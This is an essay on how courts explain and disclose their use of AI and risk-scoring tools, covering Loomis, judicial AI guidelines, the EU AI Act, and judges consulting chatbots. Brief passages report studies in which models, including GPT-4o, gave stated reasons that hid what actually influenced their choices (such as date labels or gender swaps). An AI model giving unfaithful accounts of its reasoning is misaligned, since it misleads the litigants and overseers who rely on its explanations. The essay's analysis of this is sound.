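Kolarova and Schmude report a similar view from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. Even when a human decides, people rarely care about the exact thought process. They want to know whether the decision can be defended by appeal to shared norms and legitimate goals. The defendant could not learn that from an exact account of how the tool calculated 30 per cent.

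That much seems right, but the red sports car example also shows why a court needs causal information. People could object to the rule because the system was open. If it had been opaque, the hospital could have given the same justification, that it used only accepted medical factors, and patients would probably have believed it. A justification describes what a system is supposed to do, so people also need some evidence that the system does it.

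In Kolarova and Schmude's framework, the institution states its goals and norms, then supplies a record showing that the system kept to them. A court using a model for bail decisions would justify its cut-off and publish tests of what changes the score. These tests need not require access to the model's internal workings. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, found the influence of religion by changing one sentence and comparing the model's answers.

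### General, faithful, interpretable

To decide how much causal information a litigant needs, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* what explanations are for. They focus on a litigant's ability to contest a result. They ask whether an explanation should be general or specific, whether it must be faithful or merely plausible, and whether a court should choose an interpretable model even if it is less accurate.

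ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict outcomes, comes with a general description of how it works. Brazil's INACIA system sorts cases by legal merit and gives specific reasons for each result. But a language model writes those reasons, so they may not reflect how the system reached that result.

Metikoš and van Domselaar put their questions to four theories of procedural justice. The last row of the table gives their own answer.

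| Theory | Purpose of a fair procedure | General or specific? | Must it be faithful? | Give up accuracy for an interpretable model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and economics | To keep the combined cost of mistakes and of running courts low | Specific, if worth the cost | Preferably, but savings can outweigh it | Only if the benefits exceed the costs |
| Ronald Dworkin's theory | To protect each litigant's right to a correct decision | Specific | Yes, or litigants can't find the real errors | Not if it makes wrong decisions more likely |
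| Dignitarian | To respect the litigant as a rational person who can take part | Specific | No, if the judge gives reasons that the litigant can debate | Little need |
| Relational | To treat litigants as equals and give them a voice | Specific and easy to understand | No, if the litigant is treated with care and respect | Little need |
| Metikoš and van Domselaar | To let real, unequal litigants contest a result effectively | Specific | Yes | Sometimes |

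In law and economics and in Dworkin's theory, explanations are valuable because they help to correct errors, so faithfulness is important. A defendant who is wrongly told that age made no difference will spend the hearing arguing about something else. In the dignitarian and relational theories, taking part is valuable for its own sake, so a plausible account may be enough. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a litigant could then feel heard and respected because of a friendly explanation that has nothing to do with how the system behaved, and that such explanations could become "procedural sedatives".

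They nevertheless build on the relational theory, because it accounts for some litigants having far less money, time and knowledge than others. They add that litigants must be able to challenge a model effectively, so they want faithful explanations even if the model is somewhat less accurate. They suggest that these challenges will correct some of the model's mistakes. If an interpretable tool made 22 mistakes in 100 cases and an opaque one made 20, the interpretable tool would leave fewer mistakes standing once its explanations helped litigants correct more than two extra mistakes.

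No one has measured whether that happens in court, and there is reason to doubt it. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss the "transparency fallacy", the mistake of expecting ordinary litigants and their lawyers to audit software. However, sacrificing accuracy for interpretability may often be unnecessary. Metikoš and van Domselaar also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that interpretable models can predict reoffending as accurately as opaque ones, although they may cost more to develop.

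### If the opinion persuades

In his 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed evaluating an AI judge by whether its written opinions persuade. If expert readers who don't know who wrote each opinion find the AI's as good as those of human judges, he argued, we should accept the AI as a judge, whatever goes on inside it.

This test is more demanding than a fairness rating from the public, because the readers are experts and cannot react just to the fact that a machine wrote the opinion. It also fits how lawyers read judgments, since they ask whether the argument is sound.

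The test can miss a hidden influence, because the influence may not show in any single opinion. Both of Claude's explanations for the loan decisions could have passed. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o chose the better of two answers to each of 100 questions. It picked the first answer 72 times when a label dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, but only 42 times when the researchers swapped the labels. It never mentioned the dates in its reasons, and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

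Expert readers could easily find each of those reasons persuasive. To detect the influence of the dates, they would have to compare opinions on cases that differ only in a detail that should not matter. Adding such pairs would make Volokh's test much stronger, although it would then measure consistency as well as persuasion.

### Human judges have hidden motives too

A defender of model-written reasons can reply that nobody tests human judges this way. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that demanding full transparency from machines sets a double standard, because a judge's upbringing or mood may affect a ruling without being mentioned in it. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) cites research in which defendants' ethnicity and gender influenced judicial decisions. The human judges in the war crimes appeal never mentioned the sympathy that seemed to sway them.

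Courts already largely accept a justification without a causal explanation. According to Babic and colleagues, an American appeal judge reviews the trial judge's stated reasons and does not try to discover what really caused the ruling, partly because several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same result.

A model can be questioned about a decision more freely than a judge can, which weakens one part of the usual answer that judges, unlike models, can be questioned, appealed and held to stated reasons. A defendant can argue with the judge at the hearing, but in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the US Supreme Court took it for granted that nobody may later examine a judge about the thinking behind a decision. A model can be questioned any number of times. Its answers may be no more faithful than its original reasons, but a court can also rerun the case with one detail changed, which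 it can't do with a magistrate.

Appeals do not clearly distinguish judges from models either. An appeal court that reviews only the stated reasons may let a well-written pretext stand, whoever wrote it. In bail cases, there may be little to review. In the Harris County records that Manchanda and colleagues studied, magistrates certify on a form that they explained the reasons and evidence to the defendant or a lawyer. On one such form, somebody had ticked the boxes for both a personal and a secured bond, although a defendant cannot receive both at the same hearing.

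The strongest part of the answer is that stated reasons bind a judge. Suppose a judge rules that a hospital stay excuses a missed court date. The next defendant's lawyer can quote that ruling, and the judge must then follow it or explain how the new case differs. This limits the effect of hidden motives, even if nobody discovers them. The limit is loose, since the Harris County magistrates did not always treat similar cases alike. But there was nobody to hold GPT-5.2 to its principle about active measures when the men and women were swapped.

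A judge who adopts a model's reasons becomes answerable for them, which restores some of this discipline. But judges sometimes find that a ruling "won't write" when they try to set down the argument, discover that it fails, and change their minds. A judge who doesn't work out the reasons loses this check, because a model can write a fluent page for either side.

It is also reasonable to ask more of a model than of a judge because a model can affect many more cases. One judge's prejudice affects one courtroom, and other judges may not share it, but a hidden influence in a widely used tool is present wherever courts use it. Lazar makes this point about COMPAS, noting that the chief executive of the company behind it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. The higher standard is also easier for a model to meet,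 because a court can test the model before any defendant receives its reasons. The court can run a thousand old bail records through it twice, changing only the defendant's age, and count how many recommendations change and how many of the explanations mention age.

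## What do courts now tell people about their use of models?

Most courts tell litigants much less than such a test would reveal. A defendant may learn about a model from a standard warning in the case file, from guidelines the courts wrote for their judges, or from a judge who chooses to mention it.

### The warnings in Loomis

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on what a judge should know before using a risk score. Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with a COMPAS bar chart that rated his risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending, each from one to ten. All three scores were high. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an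 individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk tools.

Loomis could read 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12), and could correct any mistakes. Neither he nor the judge could find out how the company weighted the answers. A defence expert testified that the judge didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin still held that judges could consider the score within certain limits.

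Judges may use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together. Loomis faced prison or probation, so a score that counted against probation also counted in favour of prison.

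Any report that contains a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population;
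- the tool's purpose was to help the prison authorities with treatment, supervision and parole, and not to help judges with sentencing.

The list of warnings is frank, but the court wrote it for judges. A defence lawyer sees the same report and can raise the warnings, but nobody has to explain them to the defendant. The warnings also give no sense of how serious the problems are, so a judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it.

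There seems to be no study of whether the warnings changed how Wisconsin judges use the scores. In studies of similar efforts, explaining likelihood ratios to lay people barely changed how they used the ratios, and American court professionals made much the same release decisions whether they saw a single risk figure or a range. Researchers could test the warnings by giving judges invented cases with and without them and checking whether the warnings make sentences follow the scores less closely.

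The duty to name other factors is a weak check too, because a judge can nearly always cite the crime and the defendant's record. At a later hearing, Loomis's judge explained that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. But at sentencing the judge had listed the risk tools among the reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis heard two accounts of the score's role and couldn't find out which was accurate.

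### Rules that judges write for themselves

The Wisconsin court considered one product that produced one kind of score. Generative AI can affect a judgment at almost any stage, from reading the file to polishing the final text, and several court systems now have rules on how their judges may use it.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, commits judges to a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI may support their decisions but not replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a judge may not let AI determine the outcome of a case or take over the reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the requirement that the responsible judge review,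 verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which keep data in the UK and cannot search the web. Pilots have tested AI for summaries, transcripts, chronologies, document analysis and writing in accessible language.

The position statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), published a year earlier, which covers what judges must tell the parties. Under the guidance, judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, but they must read the underlying documents themselves and are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. Both documents are online, so litigants can learn what judges in general may do with AI, but not necessarily whether the judge in their own case used it.

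Litigants may have to be more open than judges. If a judge suspects that someone without a lawyer used a chatbot to write a submission, the guidance encourages the judge to ask about it and any accuracy checks. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). A decent reason for treating judges differently is that a witness statement is evidence and loses much of its value if the words aren't the witness's own, whereas the parties can test a judgment by reading its reasons.

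A judge's reasons don't always reveal what the AI got wrong. Suppose a judge relies on an AI summary of the bail file that leaves out a hospital letter. The judgment won't mention the letter, and the defendant can't tell whether the judge read it and thought it unimportant or never saw it. The duty to read the underlying documents should prevent this, but only if a busy judge follows it.

The error was easier to spot in Quebec, where the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a judge had issued a decision citing cases that did not exist. Four levels of court, from the Court of Appeal to the municipal courts, then jointly adopted ten pages of guidelines, which the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) describes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. The guidelines allow judges to use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to find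 information in a specified set of sources, and for administrative work. Judges may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, reason about the law, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. Judges who are in doubt should not use it, and they cannot blame the tool for a mistake.

The Quebec guidelines don't require judges to disclose any of this to the parties. The rules for judges are strict, but litigants have few ways to find out whether a judge broke them. Lee points out that the only reliable sign is a false citation, so the losing side's lawyer has to check the citations.

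*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares how courts in Brazil, China and the United States use AI to decide cases, manage their work and deal with the public. In March 2025 Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615. The resolution lets judges draft decisions with generative AI if they review the result and remain responsible for it. Judges can choose whether to mention the AI in the decision, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically. The resolution also bars courts from supporting a decision with tools that predict reoffending from a person's characteristics or behaviour, so a Brazilian judge could not have given Loomis's score as a reason.

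An internal record doesn't help defendants who don't know it exists, but an auditor could use it to compare judgments written with and without AI and check whether appeal courts overturn one kind more often.

### Judges who disclose it anyway

Some judges volunteer that they have used a model. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, told readers that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an AI tool, in producing the decision. He said he had used it mainly to summarise documents, had treated the summaries as a first draft and checked their accuracy, and had not used it for legal research. He also explained that the case was suitable because it was a procedural application that he decided on written submissions alone, without having to judge anyone's honesty.

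This took a few paragraphs and gave the parties information they could act on. If one of them thought the judge had misunderstood a document, they knew a machine's summary might be the cause.

In a 2024 judgment on a dispute between neighbours about solar panels, a judge of the Gelderland district court in the Netherlands named ChatGPT as a source for estimates of the panels' lifespan and the price of electricity. Because the judge named the source, the losing side could object that a chatbot is a poor authority on prices and offer better figures.

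The most open disclosure came in 2023, when a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's therapy. The ruling reproduced the judge's questions to ChatGPT and its answers. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found that the chatbot had not replaced the judge, because the judge had reasoned out the decision before consulting it. The court also called for guidelines. It could examine the question only because the judge had disclosed the exchange. Some American judges have also quoted chatbots on the ordinary meaning of words.

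### Arizona's presenters

Since March 2025, the Arizona Supreme Court has used two AI-generated presenters, Daniel and Victoria, to explain its rulings in short online videos. The court tells viewers that the presenters are AI-generated. The justice who wrote the opinion drafts a news release, the other justices approve the wording, and the drafting justice works with the court's communications staff to turn it into a script. The presenters read the script and do not interpret the ruling.

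The court wanted to reach people who will never read an opinion. In 2024 it had caused an outcry by ruling that the state could enforce a near-total abortion ban from 1864. Chief Justice Ann Timmer later said the court would now announce such a ruling differently.

This seems a fairly safe use of AI, because the people who made the decision also choose the words. If a video misstates a ruling, the mistake will usually come from whoever wrote the script, as with an ordinary press release. But a court's script about its own decision is unlikely to dwell on the losing side's arguments, however friendly the presenter.

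Courts also disclose AI use most clearly where it matters least. Arizona discloses that AI supplied a face and a voice, neither of which could affect anyone's case. But a Quebec judge doesn't have to disclose that AI rephrased the reasons for a decision, even though the losing party must base any appeal on those reasons.

### What a full explanation would contain

One proposal from European legal scholarship goes much further than any of these rules. Under European human rights law, judges must at least answer the arguments that could decide the case, but that duty doesn't specify what they must say about AI. The proposal would also require a *pragmatic* explanation of whether, where and how the judge used AI, and a *technical* explanation of how the system works. Judges would not have to disclose every private motive.

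The table applies the main pragmatic requirements to the bail case. The wording is invented.

| What the judge would disclose | What the defendant might read |
|---|---|
| The system and its version | "I used the county's pretrial tool, version 3." |
| Its known limits | "It does not record why a person missed a court date." |
| The stage at which the judge used it | "I saw the score before the hearing." |
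| The reason for using it | "The county supplies the score in every case." |
| Its effect on the reasoning | "It made me more concerned about your missed date." |
| Whether it changed the judge's first view | "I had been inclined to release you." |
| Any checks | "I compared its entries with your court record." |

A judge who used generative AI would also disclose the prompts and mark the passages that came from the model, perhaps with quotation marks. UNESCO's guidelines for courts already recommend marking such passages.

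The technical explanation would at least describe the system's purpose, its design, the data behind it and how well it performs. Where necessary, the judge would also explain why it gave this result in this case. In the bail case, the explanation could include the point weights, the 30 in 100 who missed a court date, and who set the cut-off for "high risk".

The table would have helped the defendant by showing that the tool had no information about the hospital and that the score had changed the judge's mind. But a judge with sixty bail orders in a morning could not write one for each, and trying to would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Most judges also lack the training to explain how a complex model works, so they would probably copy the vendor's description. Defendants might miss the sentence about medical excuses among pages of technical detail.

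The proposal could also worsen the blame-shifting Green warns of, since judges would have to defend the design of tools they neither built nor bought. Stricter duties to give reasons also lead to more appeals. In Brazil and Mexico, where judges must already give fuller reasons, parties often appeal just because they disagree with the reasoning.

The hardest requirement to meet may be stating whether the tool changed the judge's view. The judge in Loomis answered a similar question, and nobody could verify the answer. Even an honest judge may not know how a high score affected the hearing that followed. A judge could avoid part of this problem by writing down a provisional decision before seeing the score, although that also adds work.

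Many of these objections weaken if the court explains the tool separately from the individual decision. The technical explanation is nearly the same in every case, so the court could publish it once for each tool and keep it up to date, as the Wisconsin court wanted for its warnings. The judge would then need to add only two or three sentences about the defendant. Some scholars would rather have courts keep thorough records of how they chose, tested and used a system, so that an outsider could review the whole process. Brazil's automatic log is a small step in that direction.

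### The European right to an explanation

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions that involve a computer, but neither of the main provisions fits courts well. The General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that explanations under the regulation must be clear enough for an ordinary person to understand and challenge the result, so disclosing an algorithm isn't enough. In that case, a phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The regulation usually wouldn't cover a defendant jailed by a judge who had seen a score, because a human made the decision.

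The EU's AI Act is more promising. Article 86 covers decisions that rely on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, even if a human makes the final decision. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision may ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. They do not include purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

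The right still has large gaps. A company can argue that its tool poses no significant risk and so keep it out of the high-risk category. The Act does not specify how much detail an explanation needs. Only the person affected may ask for an explanation, so a journalist investigating a bail tool has no claim under Article 86. Lazar, however, thinks officials owe such explanations to the whole community.

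It is also unclear when litigants will be able to rely on Article 86. Under the Act's original timetable, it applies from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts. If they are postponed, a litigant who invokes the right before they take effect may face the objection that no system yet counts as high-risk.

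Another provision, Article 50, requires people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who checks and signs an AI-assisted judgment would probably qualify for this exception. The careful review that most guidelines for judges require would therefore remove the duty to tell the reader.

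### Would disclosure punish honest judges?

Lee wants courts to include a disclaimer when a judge uses AI, so that lawyers know when to check the citations closely. In *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, the American judge Schlegel explains that mistakes by judges are especially serious because a ruling can become a precedent, whereas a court can penalise a lawyer who cites an invented case and the damage usually ends there. Schlegel describes a federal judge who withdrew an opinion after a lawyer noticed made-up quotations. He warns that courts will lose legitimacy if people come to believe that machines write judicial opinions or that the opinions are full of fake law.

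That fear can also be a reason for courts not to disclose their use of models, because a notice on every judgment might spread the belief that machines write them. Judges have never had to disclose other kinds of help. In many courts, law clerks draft opinions that the judge revises and signs without identifying which sentences a clerk wrote.

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig has made a similar comparison about writing in general. In a passage quoted in Willison (2026), *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, he observes that important people constantly rely on others to write for them, and that everyone has learned to ignore it. He thinks it inconsistent to shame ordinary people for using AI while the powerful use staff. That passage doesn't mention judges, but Lessig discusses AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2*, published on 4 December 2026.

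Comparing AI with human assistants supports the view that a judge who uses AI carefully deserves no more suspicion than one with good clerks. But it doesn't show that readers shouldn't be told about the help, since one could equally conclude that judges should be more open about their clerks.

A clerk also differs from a model in ways that matter to the losing party. The judge chose the clerk, can question the clerk about a doubtful sentence, and can expect the clerk to worry about being wrong. Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, which compares the two in terms of authorship, treats a judicial opinion as an exercise of government power that one judge signs only by convention. If that is right, readers have little reason to care who deserves credit for the prose, but they still have reason to care whether the judges exercised that power themselves.

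Judges who disclose that they use AI probably do lose some public trust. In the survey by Fine and colleagues, Americans rated a judge who combined expertise with an AI tool slightly lower than one who relied on expertise alone, although larger experiments found no such loss. A careful judge who discloses may therefore lose a little trust, while a careless judge who says nothing loses none unless somebody finds a fake citation. When disclosure is voluntary, even careful judges thus have a reason to stay silent. If every judge had to disclose in the same standard form, disclosure would no longer make any one judge stand out.

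Courts may also find it harder to stay silent about their use of models. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that judges will use AI to defend their own legitimacy more persuasively in writing, and that the public will become more cynical to avoid being fooled. Readers who can no longer treat a well-argued opinion as a sign that the judge worked hard on it will want other evidence.

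A sensible rule would probably depend on whether the AI could have affected the result. Most defendants would gain nothing from learning that a judge used AI to correct grammar, and people would soon stop reading a notice that appeared on every judgment for such trivial reasons. But if the judge worked from an AI summary of the file, the defendant should know and should see the summary, because the defendant is the person most likely to notice if it omits, for example, a letter from a hospital.

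## Can a court present a model's result as a judgment on shared values?

Telling a defendant that a model played a part in a ruling doesn't explain why a risk of 30 in 100 should lead to jail. A court could address this by saying who decided that it should. Somebody chose what the tool predicts, which mistakes to tolerate and where "high risk" begins. If a county made these choices in public, the judge could say that the community has settled how much risk it will accept, and then give reasons for applying that standard to this defendant.

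Even the choice of what to predict involves values. Courts worry about people who flee, but designers usually have the tool predict missed court dates, because those are much easier to find in the records. The tool then counts someone who left the country, someone who overslept and someone who was in hospital the same way. A county that thought only flight could justify jail would need data on flight, and the figure for this defendant's group would probably fall well below 30 in 100.

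The model's result is only a prediction. A court could honestly call the choices around it the community's judgment only if the community made them.

### Where the idea comes from

The American law professor Owen Fiss described courts as interpreters of shared values in his 1979 article *The Forms of Justice*. He was defending judges who had ordered states to desegregate schools and reform prisons. A constitution promises equality without saying which school a child should attend, and Fiss thought courts exist more to give such promises concrete meaning than to settle private disputes. In his view, judges earn this authority by being independent and by taking part in a dialogue in which they must hear complaints they might prefer to ignore, respond to them, and justify their answers by more than personal preference.

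Fiss gives only limited support to a judge who says "the community chose this". He thinks judges should interpret public values, not poll the public, and that they sometimes have to tell the community it is wrong. If a county voted to jail everyone with a risk above 2 in 100, a good judge would ask whether that was compatible with the right to liberty, however many people had voted for it. In a 1983 article about bureaucracy in the courts, Fiss also worried that judges who sign work done by others lose the dialogue that justifies their power. A pretrial tool creates a version of this problem, because officials who never hear the defendant choose the cut-off that the judge uses.

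The idea of the community comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. *Law's Empire* (1986) describes a society whose members treat the law as a set of rules they have bargained over and owe one another nothing beyond the exact terms. In a "community of principle", by contrast, people accept that the principles behind their rules also govern cases the rules don't mention. If the rule is "two points for a missed date", the defendant's hospital stay makes no difference. But a missed date counts because it suggests that someone may not come back, and being in hospital hardly suggests that. A community that cared about the principle would want the judge to acknowledge this.

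Dworkin also objected to laws that settle a question of principle by giving each side half of what it wants, such as an imaginary law that allows abortion only to women born in even years. Nobody can defend the result. A committee could build such a compromise into a risk tool without the public noticing. Suppose half the members think it unfair to count a defendant's age, so the committee agrees to count it for theft but not for assault. The judge would then have no principled reason to give a young person accused of theft for counting age in their case.

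### Judges who could themselves be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a democratic argument for human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They think that people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, which they call role-reversibility. They see the criminal jury as the clearest example. A juror can look at the accused and think "there but for the grace of god", and this makes the verdict a form of self-rule, because the people who impose the rule also live under it. An AI system has nothing to fear from a verdict, so they advise waiting to introduce robot judges until there are robot defendants.

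Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in another way. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own rules because they would otherwise be careless or cruel to people unlike themselves. If so, a system with other safeguards against carelessness and cruelty might not need its judges to be vulnerable in this way.

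The argument applies to the people who choose the cut-off as much as to the judge. A bail judge could in theory end up as a defendant, but most never will. If everyone on the county's committee had a steady job and no record, they would all score zero and could set the line for "high risk" almost anywhere without being affected. A county that wanted to claim that its citizens had bound themselves would need committee members who had been scored or could easily imagine being scored.

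Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that putting oneself in the defendant's place makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. A judge in a hybrid procedure can still be merciful, but that mercy is the judge's own, so a ruling that attributes everything to the community's standard would leave it out.

In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti, who studies juries, argues that an AI tool measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must also ask what kind it is. They may need to talk more, or the evidence may be too thin. Twelve jurors who must agree before they convict share a heavy moral responsibility, and they face the accused. A county that sets a cut-off at a public meeting shares responsibility in a much weaker sense, because most residents will never meet the people jailed under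 the cut-off or know that the meeting took place.

### Does it hurt a court to admit that values play a part?

Judges may hesitate to talk about values because they fear the public will stop believing in the law. The American legal scholar Iuliano discusses the US Supreme Court's public account of how it decides cases as a possible "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that holds a society together. If people supported courts only because they thought judges applied rules mechanically, a ruling that openly weighed missed court dates against needless jailing would threaten that support.

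Gibson and Caldeira (2011), in *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?*, tested that belief on a representative sample of Americans interviewed in 2005 and 2006. About 65 per cent agreed that Supreme Court judges have a great deal of leeway, and 57 per cent agreed that judges often base decisions on their personal beliefs while claiming to follow the law. Only 1.9 per cent gave the mechanical answer to all four questions about how judges decide. Yet the Court had plenty of support. For example, three-quarters rejected the idea that it might be better to abolish the Court if it made many unpopular decisions.

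People who knew more about the Court also supported it more (a correlation of 0.36). When Gibson and Caldeira considered several beliefs together, support was highest among people who thought that judges' political views affect their decisions, and among people who rejected the statement that the judges are "little more than politicians in robes". They explain this by distinguishing principled discretion, in which a judge sincerely tries to reach the right answer, from strategic discretion, in which a politician pursues personal advantage. People seem able to accept principled discretion.

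This is encouraging for a court that wants to be open about value choices, though the evidence has limits. Gibson and Caldeira say they are describing which beliefs go together, not claiming that one causes another. They also asked about the Supreme Court, which few people have dealt with. Their account suggests a risk for the shared-values ruling, too. They expect people to see legislators as typical politicians who serve themselves, and they cite research that traces low opinions of Congress to this view. A judge who says "the elected board chose this cut-off" may name the right source of authority and still make the ruling look more political. Relying on the board's choice gives the cut-off more normative legitimacy, but it could reduce the ruling's sociological legitimacy.

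Public support for the Supreme Court has also proved less durable than it looked in 2011. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, reports that in three surveys in 2020 and 2021, between 26 and 32 per cent of people gave no supportive answer to any of three questions about the Court. The figure rose to 45 per cent in July 2022, just after the *Dobbs* ruling on abortion, and was still 41 per cent in February 2023. Many Americans may accept that judges use values until a ruling goes against a value they care deeply about. Support was strongest among people who believed in the rule of law, and Gibson thinks such beliefs may be slowly rebuilding support for the Court.

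### Asking the public about a tool

Pennsylvania has come closer than most places to letting the public debate a risk tool. In 2010, its legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt one for judges to use at sentencing. The commission published drafts and held public hearings in 2018, where most speakers opposed the plan. Public defenders and civil-liberties groups argued that a tool based on criminal records would carry the effects of unequal policing into sentences. The commission delayed its vote, revised the tool and adopted it in September 2019. The final version flags cases where the judge should seek more information about the defendant but does not recommend a sentence.

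The hearings therefore changed what a judge may do with the result. Most speakers wanted no tool at all, but the hearings didn't give the public that choice because the legislature had already decided that there would be one. A Pennsylvania judge could truthfully tell a defendant that the commission had consulted the public, but many of the people who spoke at the hearings would object if the judge also said that the tool expressed the community's values.

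Hearings also attract people who already have strong opinions. A citizens' jury avoids this by recruiting a mixed group of ordinary people and paying them for their time. The jurors question experts before they decide. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office) and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, used two such juries to ask how much explanation people want from AI. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors considered four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants, and deciding whether to offer someone accused of a minor offence a rehabilitation programme. In each, they compared more accurate systems that explained less with less accurate systems that explained more.

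The jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. In the other two, they thought explanation was at least as important as accuracy. This is some evidence that people would accept a somewhat less accurate tool in a criminal case to get an explanation. A survey could not have shown this as well, because few respondents would have thought about the question for five days.

The juries had only 36 members, though, and the question they were asked assumed that a system must be less accurate to be explainable, which some computer scientists dispute for tools that predict reoffending. The jurors also advised on general guidance and did not choose a cut-off, so no judge could say that they had settled anything for a particular court.

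Later panels have covered broader subjects. Eleven members of the public formed the People's Panel on AI, which followed the events around the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and made recommendations. In 2024, Belgium invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing AI policy for the European Union. Both panels suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but neither was asked to design a tool for a court.

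### Using chatbots to find out how people talk

Some American judges have asked a chatbot, as a much cheaper way to consult the community. The best-known is Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints Newsom's separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. James Snell had installed a trampoline at ground level, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge, and the question was whether this counted as "landscaping" under his insurance policy.

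Newsom believes judges should give words their ordinary meaning. He found the dictionaries disagreed over whether landscaping had to be natural or decorative. Photographs of the trampoline gave him a gut feeling that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't explain it and didn't trust it. Partly as a joke, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which gave a sensible definition and answered that installing such a trampoline could be part of landscaping. The court decided the case on another ground, because Snell had stated in his application that he did no work on recreational equipment.

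Newsom argues that models can help interpret legal texts because they learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people use a word. He also thinks that citizens as well as judges can use them, which could "democratize" interpretation. He doubts that dictionaries are as transparent as lawyers assume, since editors choose which words and meanings to include.

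Newsom returned to the subject a few months later. In *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld a longer sentence for a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, holding that he had "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom agreed that earlier rulings required this result but thought those rulings were wrong. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The varied wording worried him at first, but he found that the answers shared a "common core" in which restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. He concluded that the variation was a good sign, because people stopped in the street would also give slightly different answers that mostly agreed.

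Ten answers from one model are all drawn from the same set of probabilities, so they are a poor substitute for answers from thirty strangers who speak English. If Newsom had set the temperature to zero, a model would have given him much the same answer every time, and that consistency would not have shown how widely people agree. The three models were also trained on much of the same text, so their answers are not independent of one another. Their makers then train them further to be helpful and polite, which can change how they define things.

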